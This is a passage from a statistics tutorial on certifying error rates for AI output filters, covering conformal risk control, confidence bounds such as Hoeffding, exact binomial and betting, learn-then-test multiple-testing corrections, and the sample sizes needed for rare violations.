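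Snell and Griffiths treat the true risk at a given setting as uncertain and build a distribution for an upper bound on it, using the sorted calibration losses, the worst-case loss B, and random gaps between them. The mean of that distribution is (L₁ + … + Lₙ + B)/(n + 1), the same quantity used in the conformal risk control rule. The rule therefore requires only that this mean be below the target. Snell and Griffiths instead required 95% of the distribution to lie below the target. On MS COCO, this cut the share of splits over the target to 5.11%, and the average list grew only from 2.93 to 3.04 labels.

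The expectation guarantee is more efficient than a high-probability guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the gap between the target and the average risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas for high-probability methods it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Using 100 times as many labels therefore shrinks the first gap by a factor of 100 but the second by only a factor of 10. Much of the high-probability methods' extra caution, however, protects against an unlucky draw of calibration data.

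### Spending the leftover budget

When the average risk falls below the target, the company is withholding outputs it could have released. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, by Bai and Ramdas, closes part of this gap without weakening the expectation guarantee.

Bai and Ramdas use the same leave-one-out calculation as above. For any n + 1 examples, they hold out each in turn, calibrate on the rest, and add up the held-out losses. They prove that a procedure that ignores the order of its calibration examples meets the target under every exchangeable distribution if and only if this total is at most (n + 1)α for every possible collection of n + 1 examples. When the total is lower, their method, *recertification*, divides the difference equally among the n + 1 held-out positions and loosens the setting until some position has used up its share.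 The company does not know what the next example will be, so it checks every possibility and keeps the strictest setting.

In a small case from the paper, the loss is 1 − λ on a high example and half that on a low one. There are two calibration examples and the target is 50%, so the budget for three examples is 1.5. If both calibration examples are low, the ordinary rule gives λ = 0.5. The refinement by Yeh and colleagues, which uses a separate bound for each setting (here 1 − λ), gives λ = 0.25.

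Suppose the next example is high. Holding it out leaves two low examples, which give λ = 0.25 and a held-out loss of 0.75. Holding out either low example leaves one of each kind, which gives λ = 0.4 and a held-out loss of 0.30 each time. The three losses total 1.35, which leaves 0.15 unused, or 0.05 for each position. The loss on a high example may therefore rise from 0.75 to 0.80, so λ can fall to 0.20. A low next example would allow an even lower λ, so the answer is 0.20. Repeating the calculation from the new settings lowers λ further, towards 0.125.

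Bai and Ramdas tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. For each photograph, the system could name one class, name a group, or return all 100 classes. The loss measured how far up the tree the answer would have had to move to include the true class. They used 50 calibration images, a 15% target and 300 random splits. In the version that gave more specific answers when the classifier was more confident, conformal risk control averaged a risk of 14.21% and returned an average of 10.77 labels. After 500 rounds of recertification, the risk rose to 14.95% and the average number of labels fell by 17%, to 8.92.

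Most of that gain needed many rounds, since one round reduced the average only to 10.59 labels. The first 50 rounds achieved at least 95% of the final gain in correct, specific answers. All 500 rounds took about 138 milliseconds per test image, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for the ordinary rule. When the threshold depends on individual scores, as it did here, the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of calibration examples that have a non-zero loss.

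In another version, every image got the same mix of specific and general answers, and nearly all the improvement came from the refinement by Yeh and colleagues. At a 2% target, the ordinary rule had an average risk of 0.04%, because adding B = 1 for the unseen image used up almost all of the allowed risk. The refinement raised the average risk to 1.96%, which left recertification almost no room for further improvement.

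The method offers little to the company in the running example. Leaving out each of 1,000 outputs in turn produces exactly ten released violations, which uses the whole budget. A sample size such as 1,098 leaves part of the budget unused, but an equal share of the leftover is always less than one violation, and a yes/no loss cannot rise by a fraction unless the system releases some outputs at random. The gains are also largest for small samples. Under the conditions of the lower bound, the shortfall is at most 2B/(n + 1), which is almost four percentage points with 50 examples but only 0.2 points with 999.

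Recertification also moves the average risk closer to the target, which leaves a smaller margin if the calibration sample is unlucky. This is fine for a company that accepts a long-run rate of 15%, but one that treats its target as a maximum may prefer to keep the larger margin.

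## Bounding the error rate with high confidence

Under conformal risk control, the company's threshold has a true risk above 1% in 46% of calibration draws. To reduce that share to at most a chosen δ, Bates and colleagues compute an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting. They call the method *risk-controlling prediction sets* because they apply it to sets of labels, but it works the same way for a release threshold.

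For each setting λ, the company uses the calibration losses to compute a number R̂⁺(λ) that satisfies

P(R(λ) ≤ R̂⁺(λ)) ≥ 1 − δ

It then chooses

λ̂ = the smallest λ for which R̂⁺(λ′) < α at every λ′ ≥ λ

The company starts at the fallback and loosens the setting until the bound reaches 1%. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the risk never rises as the setting tightens, the true risk at λ̂ is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

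### Why one bound at a time is enough

Each bound is reliable for a single setting fixed in advance, but the company picks λ̂ after looking at all the bounds. This would normally weaken the guarantee, but monotonicity prevents that.

Suppose the true risk falls to exactly 1% at λ = 0.60. The company does not know this value, but it is the same whichever outputs the company draws. Every setting with a risk above 1% is looser than 0.60. To choose one of them, say 0.55, the company must have found a bound below 1% at every setting from 0.55 upwards, including 0.60. Because the true risk at 0.60 is 1%, the bound there must have been wrong, which happens in at most 5% of draws. Every bad choice requires this same error, so the 5% limit holds however many settings the company searches.

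The argument requires only that the risk be monotone, whereas conformal risk control requires the loss on every example to be monotone.

The user also has to fix the target in advance. In *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the target is instead chosen from the data, using MS COCO photographs. They picked the threshold that best balanced missed labels against false ones, then set the target to an ordinary upper bound on the miss rate at that threshold. With 300 or 500 calibration images and δ = 10%, the true miss rate exceeded the target in 14% of trials. They also prove a bound for monotone losses that holds at all thresholds at once, so the user can choose any threshold after seeing the data. Its margin is √(log(e/δ)/2n), or 4.5 percentage points in the running example.

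### Bounds for yes/no losses

The simplest upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For losses between 0 and 1, with R̂(λ) as the average calibration loss, it is

R̂⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

With n = 999 and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so this bound cannot certify a 1% target even if the sample contains no violations. The margin is wide because it allows for the most variable case, an error rate near 50%. Bates and colleagues include the formula only as an illustration. The formula is easy to compute by hand and can be good enough for a loose target and a large sample.

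Hoeffding also proved a tighter version, which uses relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two rates are. If the true risk is R, the chance of an average loss of t or less, for t below R, is at most

exp(−n·h(t, R)), where h(t, R) = t log(t/R) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − R))

The upper bound is the largest R for which this expression, with t set to the observed average, is at least δ. If the risk were any higher, an average this low would be too unlikely. This version allows three released violations among the 999 outputs.

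The Bentkus inequality compares the losses with coin flips:

P(R̂ ≤ t) ≤ e · P(Binom(n, R) ≤ ⌈nt⌉)

Here Binom(n, R) is the number of violations among n independent outputs when each is a violation with probability R, and ⌈nt⌉ is nt rounded up. The inequality also holds for fractional losses, because yes/no losses are the worst case up to the factor e, about 2.72. It also allows three violations. Bates and colleagues combine it with the relative-entropy version by taking the smaller probability, and call the result the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound.

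For yes/no losses, the factor e is unnecessary. The *exact binomial bound*, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the largest R for which P(Binom(n, R) ≤ k) is at least δ, where k is the number of released violations in the sample. For a sample of 999, the bound is 0.91% with four violations and 1.05% with five, so the company can release at most four, while conformal risk control allows nine. Bates and colleagues recommend always using the exact bound for yes/no losses.

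### Bounds that use the variance

Fractional losses often vary much less than yes/no losses. If a model misses between 6% and 10% of every polyp, a few dozen images determine its average loss quite precisely, but the bounds above do not take advantage of this. The *empirical Bernstein bound* does, using the sample standard deviation σ̂:

R̂⁺ = R̂ + σ̂√(2 log(2/δ)/n) + 7 log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The last term is large in small samples. In the running example it is 0.86 points, so the bound certifies 1% only if there are no violations. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* notes that in very small samples, this term alone can exceed Hoeffding's whole margin. With δ = 5% and the formulas given here, this happens with 51 or fewer examples, whatever the variance.

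The *betting bound* from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, also adapts to the variance and is usually much tighter. Bates and colleagues use a one-sided version of it.

1. Pick a candidate value for the risk, say R = 1%, and start with $1.
2. Before looking at each calibration example, choose a stake ν between 0 and 1, based only on earlier examples.
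3. Look at the loss L and multiply the money by 1 − ν(L − R). With ν = 1, a loss of 0 earns 1% and a loss of 1 costs 99%.
4. If the money ever exceeds 1/δ, here $20, rule out this value of R.
5. Repeat for other values. The upper bound is the smallest R ruled out.

If the true risk is R, the game is fair, because the player's expected gain in each round is zero. Ville's inequality implies that a player who starts a fair game with $1 and can never go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The procedure therefore rules out the true risk in at most 5% of draws.

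Any staking rule that uses only past examples gives a valid bound, but a good rule gives a tighter one. Bates and colleagues set

νᵢ = min{1, √(2 log(1/δ) / (n σ̂²ᵢ₋₁))}

where σ̂²ᵢ₋₁ estimates the variance from the earlier examples. The less the losses have varied, the larger the stake.

The result depends on the order of the examples. In the running example, if roughly the first 325 outputs include no released violations, the money passes $20 and the bound certifies 1%, whatever comes later. Five violations around the 300th output would wipe out nearly all the money, and it could not recover over the remaining 700 outputs. The company therefore has to shuffle the examples once, without looking at the losses, and keep that order. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, warn that sorting by detector score invalidates the bound. Waudby-Smith and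 Ramdas suggest averaging the money over many shuffles to remove this dependence, though in their experience it neither helped nor hurt.

Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on a million simulated samples per setting. The betting bound was the tightest for every continuous loss distribution they tried, and about as tight as Hoeffding–Bentkus for yes/no losses. The betting bound is MAPIE's recommended choice for bounded losses.

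Newer staking rules give even narrower intervals. *STaR-Bets* (2025) recalculates the best stake at every step. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, derive stakes that give confidence intervals whose width approaches, in large samples, what the normal distribution would give. For a two-sided 95% interval, that is 1.96σ/√n on each side, where σ is the standard deviation of the losses, compared with 2.72σ/√n for the improved empirical Bernstein interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. In simulations with nine distributions, the intervals from the 2026 paper were narrower than those of *STaR-Bets* once the sample was large enough.

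Using the normal approximation directly, by adding 1.645σ̂/√n to the average loss, fails badly when violations are rare. If a sample contains no violations, the average loss and σ̂ are both zero, so the bound is zero even after only ten examples. With a true risk of 0.1%, about 37% of samples of 999 contain no violations, and the bound is too low in all of them.

The table compares the bounds for a 1% target and δ = 5%.

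| Bound | Released violations allowed among 999 | Examples needed if there are no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | Cannot certify | 14,979 |
| Relative-entropy Hoeffding | 3 | 299 |
| Bentkus | 3 | 398 |
| Exact binomial | 4 | 299 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 | 862 |
| Betting | Depends on order | About 310 |

### Sample sizes for rare violations

If a sample of n examples contains no violations, the exact bound certifies the target α when (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ. At δ = 5%, this takes about 3/α examples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and gives sample sizes of 299 for a target of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, 29,956 for 0.01% and 299,572 for 0.001%. With the simple Hoeffding bound, the required sample size grows with 1/α², reaching about 150 million examples for a 0.01% target.

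Kaur reviewed eight public test suites used to evaluate AI models. The largest had 2,100 items. A perfect score on that suite gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the error rate, so none of the eight is large enough to certify a 0.1% target.

These sample sizes are minimums, and they are enough only if the sample contains no violations. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), which certifies how reliably a model reads long inputs, calculates that allowing one failure at a 1% target raises the requirement from 299 trials to 473. Allowing two, three or four failures raises it to 628, 773 or 913. Looser targets require far fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), on policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives 45, 77, 105 and 132 trials for zero, one, two and three failures at a 5% target and 90% confidence.

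The company has to choose the sample size before it starts. Suppose it plans to label 299 outputs and, if it finds one violation, to label another 174 and apply the 473-output test. If the true risk is just above 1%, the company would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances. Betting methods can let the company stop at any time, as long as the stakes do not depend on a planned sample size.

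The counts also assume independent examples. Kaur notes that test prompts often come from a small number of templates, so their results are correlated. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, 299 prompts provide roughly as much information as 157 independent ones.

### How the bounds compare on small samples

Zhou and Wang ran a simulation with 200 examples, a true error rate of 10% and δ = 5%. The average upper bound was 18.7% for simple Hoeffding, 15.6% for betting and 14.3% for the exact binomial. They also used 200 examples to calibrate simulated detectors that could decline to answer. Simple Hoeffding certified no answers in eight of nine settings. In one of those eight, the exact binomial bound let the detector answer 54.5% of cases and the betting bound 49.4%.

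In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) compared bounds on fractional losses from medical scans. Their model outlines 12 organs, and the loss is the share of an organ's volume that the model misses. For each sample size, they made 200 random draws of calibration scans from a cohort of 163 patients, used them to set a threshold for each organ, and tested it on the remaining scans. The target loss was 10%, with δ = 10% for the high-probability methods. Since a model can avoid missing anything by marking the whole scan, they also required that at least half of the marked volume, on average, belong to the organ.

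For six organs, the betting bound needed 25 scans to meet both requirements, and Hoeffding–Bentkus needed 30 to 40. Conformal risk control needed 10 to 15 to meet its weaker guarantee. With 25 scans, 62% to 90% of the volume marked under the betting bound was correct, depending on the organ. Under Hoeffding–Bentkus, 39% was correct for the liver and at most 1% for each of the other five organs.

The figure of 25 is partly due to selection, because Adhikary and colleagues chose the six organs for which the betting bound worked with 25 scans. The other six needed more scans or never met the requirements. But the comparison shows that a better bound can reduce the number of labels needed without changing the model.

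Adhikary and colleagues also measured how many individual patients had a loss above 10%. With 25 scans, conformal risk control kept the average loss below 10%, but 17.4% of patients exceeded that level for the worst organ. With the betting bound, the highest share for any organ was 1.0%. Neither guarantee limits the loss for an individual patient. The betting bound did better because it gave much stricter thresholds, with an average loss of at most 1.2%, compared with up to 6.6% for conformal risk control. The results cover nine organs for conformal risk control but only six for the betting bound.

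### When the stronger guarantee is worth its cost

The table shows what the high-probability guarantee requires for a 1% target, using the exact bound with δ = 5%. We assume no ties and enough violations in the sample.

| Calibration outputs | Method | Released violations allowed | Average true risk | Draws with true risk above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Conformal risk control | 2 | 1.00% | 42% |
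| 299 | Exact bound | 0 | 0.33% | 5% |
| 999 | Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| 999 | Exact bound | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |
| 9,999 | Conformal risk control | 99 | 1.00% | 49% |
| 9,999 | Exact bound | 83 | 0.84% | 5% |

With 999 outputs, the company has to aim for about half the risk it is willing to accept. If its detector separates violations well, the company loses few good outputs by doing this. With 9,999 outputs, the difference between the methods is small, so a company that can afford the labels has little reason to choose the weaker guarantee.

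The expectation guarantee is usually enough for a company that recalibrates often. It may also be the only option when labels are scarce, since the exact bound cannot certify a 1% target with 99 to 298 examples. The high-probability guarantee is worth the extra labels when one threshold will stay in use for a long time, or when the company has promised a customer or regulator that the rate will be below 1%.

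A company that has already used conformal risk control can still bound the true risk with high probability, but at a level above α. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) gives a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, under which the true risk exceeds α + γ with probability at most exp(−2nγ²). In the running example, this puts the risk below 4.9% with 95% confidence. The Beta distribution of the true risk gives a much tighter limit of about 1.6%.

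## Testing many candidate settings: learn-then-test

Risk-controlling prediction sets work because the company knows which settings are stricter, and the risk never rises as the settings get stricter. Many settings can't be ordered this way. The company might have two detectors, each with its own threshold, or a dozen versions of the assistant's instructions, and not know beforehand which thresholds or which version will let through the fewest violations. Even with a single threshold, some error rates, such as the selective error rate, can rise as the threshold tightens.

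In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues handle these cases by turning calibration into a set of statistical tests. The company lists N candidate settings and gives each one a *null hypothesis*, a claim that it keeps unless it finds strong evidence against it:

Hⱼ: R(λⱼ) > α

The procedure therefore presumes that every candidate is too risky, and rejecting Hⱼ certifies λⱼ. The candidates can differ in any way, as long as the company can compute the loss under each. Farzaneh's conference tutorial *Reliable Hyperparameter Selection* (2025) lists applications to prompt templates for language models, recommendation systems and telecommunications.

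### P-values for a risk

A *p-value* measures the evidence against a null hypothesis, and smaller values mean stronger evidence. Here the null hypothesis is that the setting's risk exceeds α. The p-value p is computed from the calibration set so that, if the null hypothesis is true, P(p ≤ u) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1. If a company certifies a setting only when its p-value is 5% or less, it will therefore certify a setting that is too risky in at most 5% of calibration draws. This test is sufficient when there is only one candidate setting.

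*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) proves that any upper confidence bound on the risk yields a p-value. The bound falls as its permitted failure probability rises, and the p-value is the smallest failure probability at which the bound is at most α. To see why this works, suppose the true risk is above α but the p-value is at most u. Then the bound with failure probability u is at most α, so it lies below the true risk, which happens with probability at most u.

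With four released violations among 999 outputs, the exact binomial bound reaches 1% at a failure probability of 2.9%, which is the p-value. For yes/no losses, this p-value can be computed directly as P(Binom(n, α) ≤ k), the chance of seeing k or fewer released violations among n outputs if the true risk were exactly α.

For other losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value:

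p = min{ exp(−n·h(min(R̂, α), α)), e·P(Binom(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) }

Here R̂ is the average calibration loss and h is the relative-entropy function used in the Hoeffding bound. Taking the smaller of the two expressions is safe because both are upper bounds on the probability of an average loss as low as the one observed. In other cases, taking the smaller of two p-values usually breaks the guarantee, because it gives a risky setting two chances to pass.

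| Released violations among 999 | Exact binomial p-value | Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0.048% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 0.27% | 0.73% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 18% |

### Bonferroni

Testing 100 candidates at the 5% level gives each risky one up to a 5% chance of being certified, so the chance of certifying at least one of them can be much higher than 5%. The naive search over thresholds has the same problem. Learn-then-test avoids it by controlling the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of certifying at least one setting that is too risky.

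The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a setting only if its p-value is at most δ/N. Each risky setting then passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so the chance that any passes is at most δ. This holds no matter how the p-values depend on one another.

With 100 candidates, the cutoff is 0.05%. The exact p-value is 0.048% for one released violation, just under the cutoff, and 0.27% for two, so the company can release only one of the labelled violations. With 104 or more candidates, it could release none. With more than 1,146, it could not certify any setting, because even zero released violations among 999 outputs would give a p-value above the cutoff.

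For thresholds on one detector, this is far more cautious than the company asked for. Looser thresholds release everything that stricter ones do, so if any risky threshold has at most one violation, the strictest risky threshold does too. That happens in at most 0.05% of draws, a hundredth of the 5% chance of failure the company accepted.

### Testing in a fixed order

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing δ. Before looking at the calibration set, the company orders the candidates from most to least likely to pass. It then tests each in turn at the full 5%, stops at the first failure, and certifies the candidates that passed.

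The company can test each candidate at the full 5% level because, as with risk-controlling prediction sets, every bad choice requires the same error. It can choose a candidate whose true risk exceeds α only if the first such candidate in the order passes its test. The calibration draw does not affect which candidate that is, and it passes in at most 5% of draws. This guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure. If the company continued, each later risky candidate would have its own chance of up to 5% of passing, and the total chance of a bad choice could exceed 5%.

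In the running example, the company would naturally test thresholds in order from the fallback towards looser ones. The 5% cutoff applies to each of the 100 thresholds, so the company can still release four labelled violations. With a fine enough grid, its average true risk is close to 0.5%, compared with about 0.2% under Bonferroni. This is the same rule as calibrating with the exact binomial bound, but the proof for fixed sequences does not require the risk to be monotone, so the guarantee holds even if the risk rises and falls along the order. A bad order only makes the result less useful. If a candidate near the front is risky or fails its test by chance, the search ends before it reaches the good ones.

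When the company expects part of the grid to be safe but does not know which part, it can start a separate run of tests from each of several points. Each run gets an equal share of δ and continues until its first failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues give about 20 evenly spaced starting points as an example. Twenty would be a poor choice in the running example, because each run would have a cutoff of 0.25% and allow one released violation, which is no better than Bonferroni. Ten starting points would allow two violations per run, and four would allow three.

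### Passing the error budget along a graph

*Sequential graphical testing* is a more general scheme that Bretz, Maurer, Brannath and Posch published in 2009 for clinical trials with a few outcomes. The company gives each candidate a share of δ and draws arrows between candidates. When a candidate passes, its share moves along the arrows to candidates that haven't passed, which makes their tests easier to pass. A fixed sequence is the special case where the first candidate starts with all of δ and each candidate has an arrow to the next.

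Suppose the company is choosing between two detectors, each with one threshold, and gives each 2.5% and an arrow to the other. Detector A releases three of the labelled violations, for a p-value of 1.0%, and passes. Its 2.5% moves to detector B, which is then tested at the full 5%. Detector B releases four violations, for a p-value of 2.9%, so it passes too, though it would have failed at Bonferroni's 2.5%. If detector A had released six violations, it would have failed, and a fixed sequence starting with A would have stopped without testing B. The graph would still have tested B at 2.5%.

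### How much the choice of correction matters

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the corrections on MS COCO photographs, using a model that lists the objects in each picture. The loss was the share of listed labels that were wrong, and its expected value is the false discovery rate. This loss is not monotone, because a stricter threshold can remove a correct label and leave a wrong one. They used 4,000 calibration and 1,000 test images, 1,001 candidate thresholds, a 20% target and δ = 10%, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits.

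With these numbers, a threshold passes the Hoeffding–Bentkus test if its observed rate is at most about 18.9% under a fixed sequence, or about 17.5% under Bonferroni. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that fixed sequences certified considerably more than Bonferroni across their experiments. But the practical gain can be small with thousands of labels. In a version of the MS COCO experiment with a 50% target, the median list had six labels under a fixed sequence and five under Bonferroni, and the 90th percentile was 13 under both.

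They also tried a single upper bound that covers every threshold at once, like the one Nguyen and colleagues prove for monotone losses. It did worst, and they calculated that it stays very conservative until the calibration set has around 100,000 examples. Such a bound has to hold even at settings the company would never consider.

### Choosing among the certified settings

Write Λ̂ for the set of certified settings. If the calibration examples are independent draws from one distribution, the p-values are valid and the correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ, then

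P(R(λ) ≤ α for every λ in Λ̂) ≥ 1 − δ

This is the main theorem of learn-then-test, and its proof takes one line. The statement fails only if Λ̂ contains a setting that is too risky, and the correction limits the probability of that. If Λ̂ is empty, the company uses the fallback.

Because the guarantee covers all the certified settings together, the company can deploy any of them and can use the same 999 outputs to choose. It might pick the setting that released the most acceptable outputs, or the cheapest one to run. The guarantee does not cover the measure used to choose. The setting that looks most useful among 50 probably owes part of its result to chance, so it is likely to be somewhat less useful in deployment than it was in the sample.

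Farzaneh and Simeone used 12 versions of a simple model as the candidates, rather than thresholds. The models classified photographs of clothing, and differed in how many image features they used and how strongly training penalised complex fits. The target was a 20% error rate with δ = 20%, and the calibration set had 10,000 images. The four versions with the most features had observed error rates of about 16% and passed the Bonferroni-corrected test. The other eight failed, some with error rates just over 20% and the rest just under 30%. Farzaneh and Simeone deployed the best of the four that passed.

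They report that, over 100 random splits, the version chosen by learn-then-test missed the target 3% of the time, while the version with the lowest observed error missed it 53% of the time. The 53% figure is hard to reconcile with the worked case, where both rules pick the same version. The failures presumably come from much smaller samples, in which the ranking of the versions is mostly due to chance.

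The freedom to choose any setting in Λ̂ depends on controlling the family-wise error rate. Farzaneh and Simeone also describe a looser correction that limits the average share of risky settings within Λ̂. That would protect a company that picked from Λ̂ at random, but a company that picks the most permissive setting is likely to choose a risky one if Λ̂ contains any.

### What the company has to fix beforehand

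The company has to choose the candidate settings, their order or graph, the loss, α and δ without looking at the calibration set. It can choose the candidates and their order or graph using training data, expert judgement or any automated search on other data. If the company tries thousands of settings on the calibration set and submits the 100 best for testing, it has in effect tested thousands, and dividing δ by 100 is not enough.

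The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues showed that choosing the target from the data is harmful. Choosing δ from the data is harmful too. Suppose the setting the company wants releases five labelled violations, which gives it a p-value of 6.7%. Raising δ to 10% after seeing that result would give the setting a second chance to pass, which the guarantee does not account for.

A valid grid can still be useless if too few of its thresholds fall within the range of the scores. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues scored how unfamiliar an image looked, and all the scores fell between 0.890 and 0.899, a range that contained only nine of the 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds. They rescaled the score by hand and note that they could have done this from the training data.

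### Limiting several risks at once

The company may want to limit released violations to 1% of outputs and wrongly withheld outputs to 5%. A candidate is too risky if it breaks either limit. The company computes a p-value for each risk and keeps the larger one. If the candidate breaks a limit, the p-value for that limit is u or less with probability at most u. The larger p-value is u or less only when both are, so the same bound applies to it. A candidate with p-values of 1.0% and 4.0% therefore has a combined p-value of 4.0% and passes at the 5% level. The company does not have to divide δ between the risks, and the method works for any number of them.

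Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their system either rejected an image as unlike its training data or returned a list of possible classes. They required it to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to leave the true class off the list for at most 1% of the images it accepted, with δ = 10%. One threshold controlled rejection and another controlled the length of the list. Each had 1,001 possible values, which gave about a million combinations. Loosening either threshold always made one of the limits harder to meet, so they drew graphs that started from safe combinations and passed the error budget towards looser ones.

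The experiment used 8,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for testing, and was repeated on 1,000 random splits. The settings chosen by graphical testing exceeded the limits in about 10% of splits, the share that δ allowed. So even with a million candidates, the correction was only slightly conservative. The true failure rate was probably somewhat lower than 10%, because 2,000 test images measure a 1% error rate only roughly, and some splits will have appeared to exceed the limit by chance. The calibrated system also correctly rejected more than 99% of 10,000 ImageNet photographs as unfamiliar.

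### Learning the order from separate data

With three or more interacting thresholds, it may be unclear which combinations are promising. Angelopoulos and colleagues faced this problem with an object detector whose three thresholds each affected all three of the error rates they wanted to limit. Their solution, *split fixed-sequence testing*, divides the calibration set in two. On the first part, they compute the p-values of every combination and look for combinations whose three p-values are nearly equal, so that no single limit is much harder to meet than the others. They order these from the smallest p-values to the largest. On the second part, they run an ordinary fixed-sequence test in that order. The original proof still applies because the second part had no influence on the order.

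*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) improves the choice of path by taking usefulness into account. Its method, *Pareto testing*, has four steps.

1. On the first part of the data, estimate every risk and every other quantity of interest, such as running cost, for each combination.
2. Discard any combination that another one beats on every measure. The rest form the Pareto frontier.
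3. Order the frontier by estimated p-value, with the combinations most likely to pass first.
4. Run a fixed-sequence test on the second part, and deploy the certified combination that does best on the quantities without a limit.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used it to speed up BERT, a language model from Google, on five text-classification tasks. The model could skip some of its attention heads, drop unimportant words or stop after an early layer, and the thresholds for these three options gave 6,480 combinations. They minimised computation while limiting the loss of accuracy to various levels between 2.5 and 20 percentage points, with δ = 10%. With 999 labels, a 1% target and δ = 5% instead, Bonferroni could not certify any of the 6,480 combinations.

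On every task and at every accuracy limit, Pareto testing found a configuration that needed less computation than those found by split fixed-sequence testing or by graph-based testing over the three thresholds. Split fixed-sequence testing did worse because it orders combinations by p-value alone, so it can use its tests on combinations that are equally accurate but need very different amounts of computation. Graph-based testing did well under strict limits but searched inefficiently under looser ones, where it had more combinations to explore. Choosing a configuration without correcting for the number of tests broke the accuracy limit more often than the permitted 10%.

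Learning the order in which to test settings uses labels that could otherwise go toward the tests themselves. If the company in the running example kept 500 of its 999 outputs for testing, a fixed sequence would allow one released violation among the 500, compared with four among all 999. For a single threshold with a monotone loss, this wastes labels because the right order is already obvious. Learning the order is worthwhile when the alternative is to test thousands of combinations without knowing which are promising.

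### Stopping early and choosing what to test next

All of these methods evaluate the candidates on a sample whose size the company sets in advance. This is expensive if each evaluation means running a robot or paying for a long language-model call. Dropping poor candidates early and stopping as soon as a good one passes would save evaluations, but ordinary p-values are not valid when checked repeatedly, because each check gives a risky setting another chance to pass by luck.

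Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, replace p-values with the betting scheme behind the Waudby-Smith and Ramdas bound. The company starts each candidate with $1 and, after each new loss L, multiplies its money by

1 + μ(α − L)

where the stake μ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − α). As with that bound, if the candidate's risk exceeds α, the chance that its money ever reaches $1/u is at most u. Statisticians call an amount like this an *e-value*, meaning a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

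The company computes a p-value for each candidate by dividing one by the most money that candidate has ever held. This p-value stays valid whenever the company stops testing, even if it stops because of the results so far. The company then applies Bonferroni or another correction as usual. With 100 candidates and δ = 5%, Bonferroni certifies a candidate when its money reaches $2,000. At a 1% target, that takes at least 757 examples, even if none of them is a violation.

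The company may also use the amounts to decide which candidate to test next. A common rule is to usually pick the uncertified candidate with the most money and occasionally pick one at random. A bad rule slows the search but cannot invalidate the result.

Farzaneh and Simeone tried this on a simulated mobile network with 20 configurations for scheduling traffic. The limit was an average delay of 10 milliseconds, with δ = 10%, and each round simulated one stretch of traffic under one configuration. Over 2,000 rounds, they compared adaptive selection with picking configurations at random. With Bonferroni, adaptive selection took about 335 rounds, on average over 200 runs, to find half as many good configurations as random picking had found by the end. With the looser correction, which tolerates a small share of risky configurations, it took about 150.

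Choosing which candidate to test next saves labels only when each candidate needs its own evaluation. When the company labels one output and knows its detector score, it knows the loss at all 100 thresholds, so choosing which threshold to test next saves nothing, though stopping early could still save labels. If the company were comparing 100 versions of the assistant's instructions, each version would produce different outputs for reviewers to label, and concentrating on the promising versions could save most of that work.

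## Error rates that do not fall steadily as the threshold tightens

Conformal risk control and risk-controlling prediction sets cannot directly control the selective error rate, the share of released outputs that break the rules, because tightening the filter can raise this rate. Suppose the detector gives six outputs scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the outputs scored 0.2 and 0.5 break the rules.

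| Setting λ | Released | Violations released | Selective error rate | Rate over all six outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 0.55 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.45 withholds one acceptable output, so the error rate rises because the same two violations are among five outputs instead of six. The rate rises again between 0.55 and 0.75, as the filter withholds two more acceptable outputs. The settings 0.55 and 0.85 would meet a 30% target, but the two between them would miss it.

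### Turning the ratio into a loss

Conformal risk control needs a loss for each example that it can average, and the selective error rate is a ratio. The rate is at most α exactly when

P(released and violating) ≤ α · P(released)

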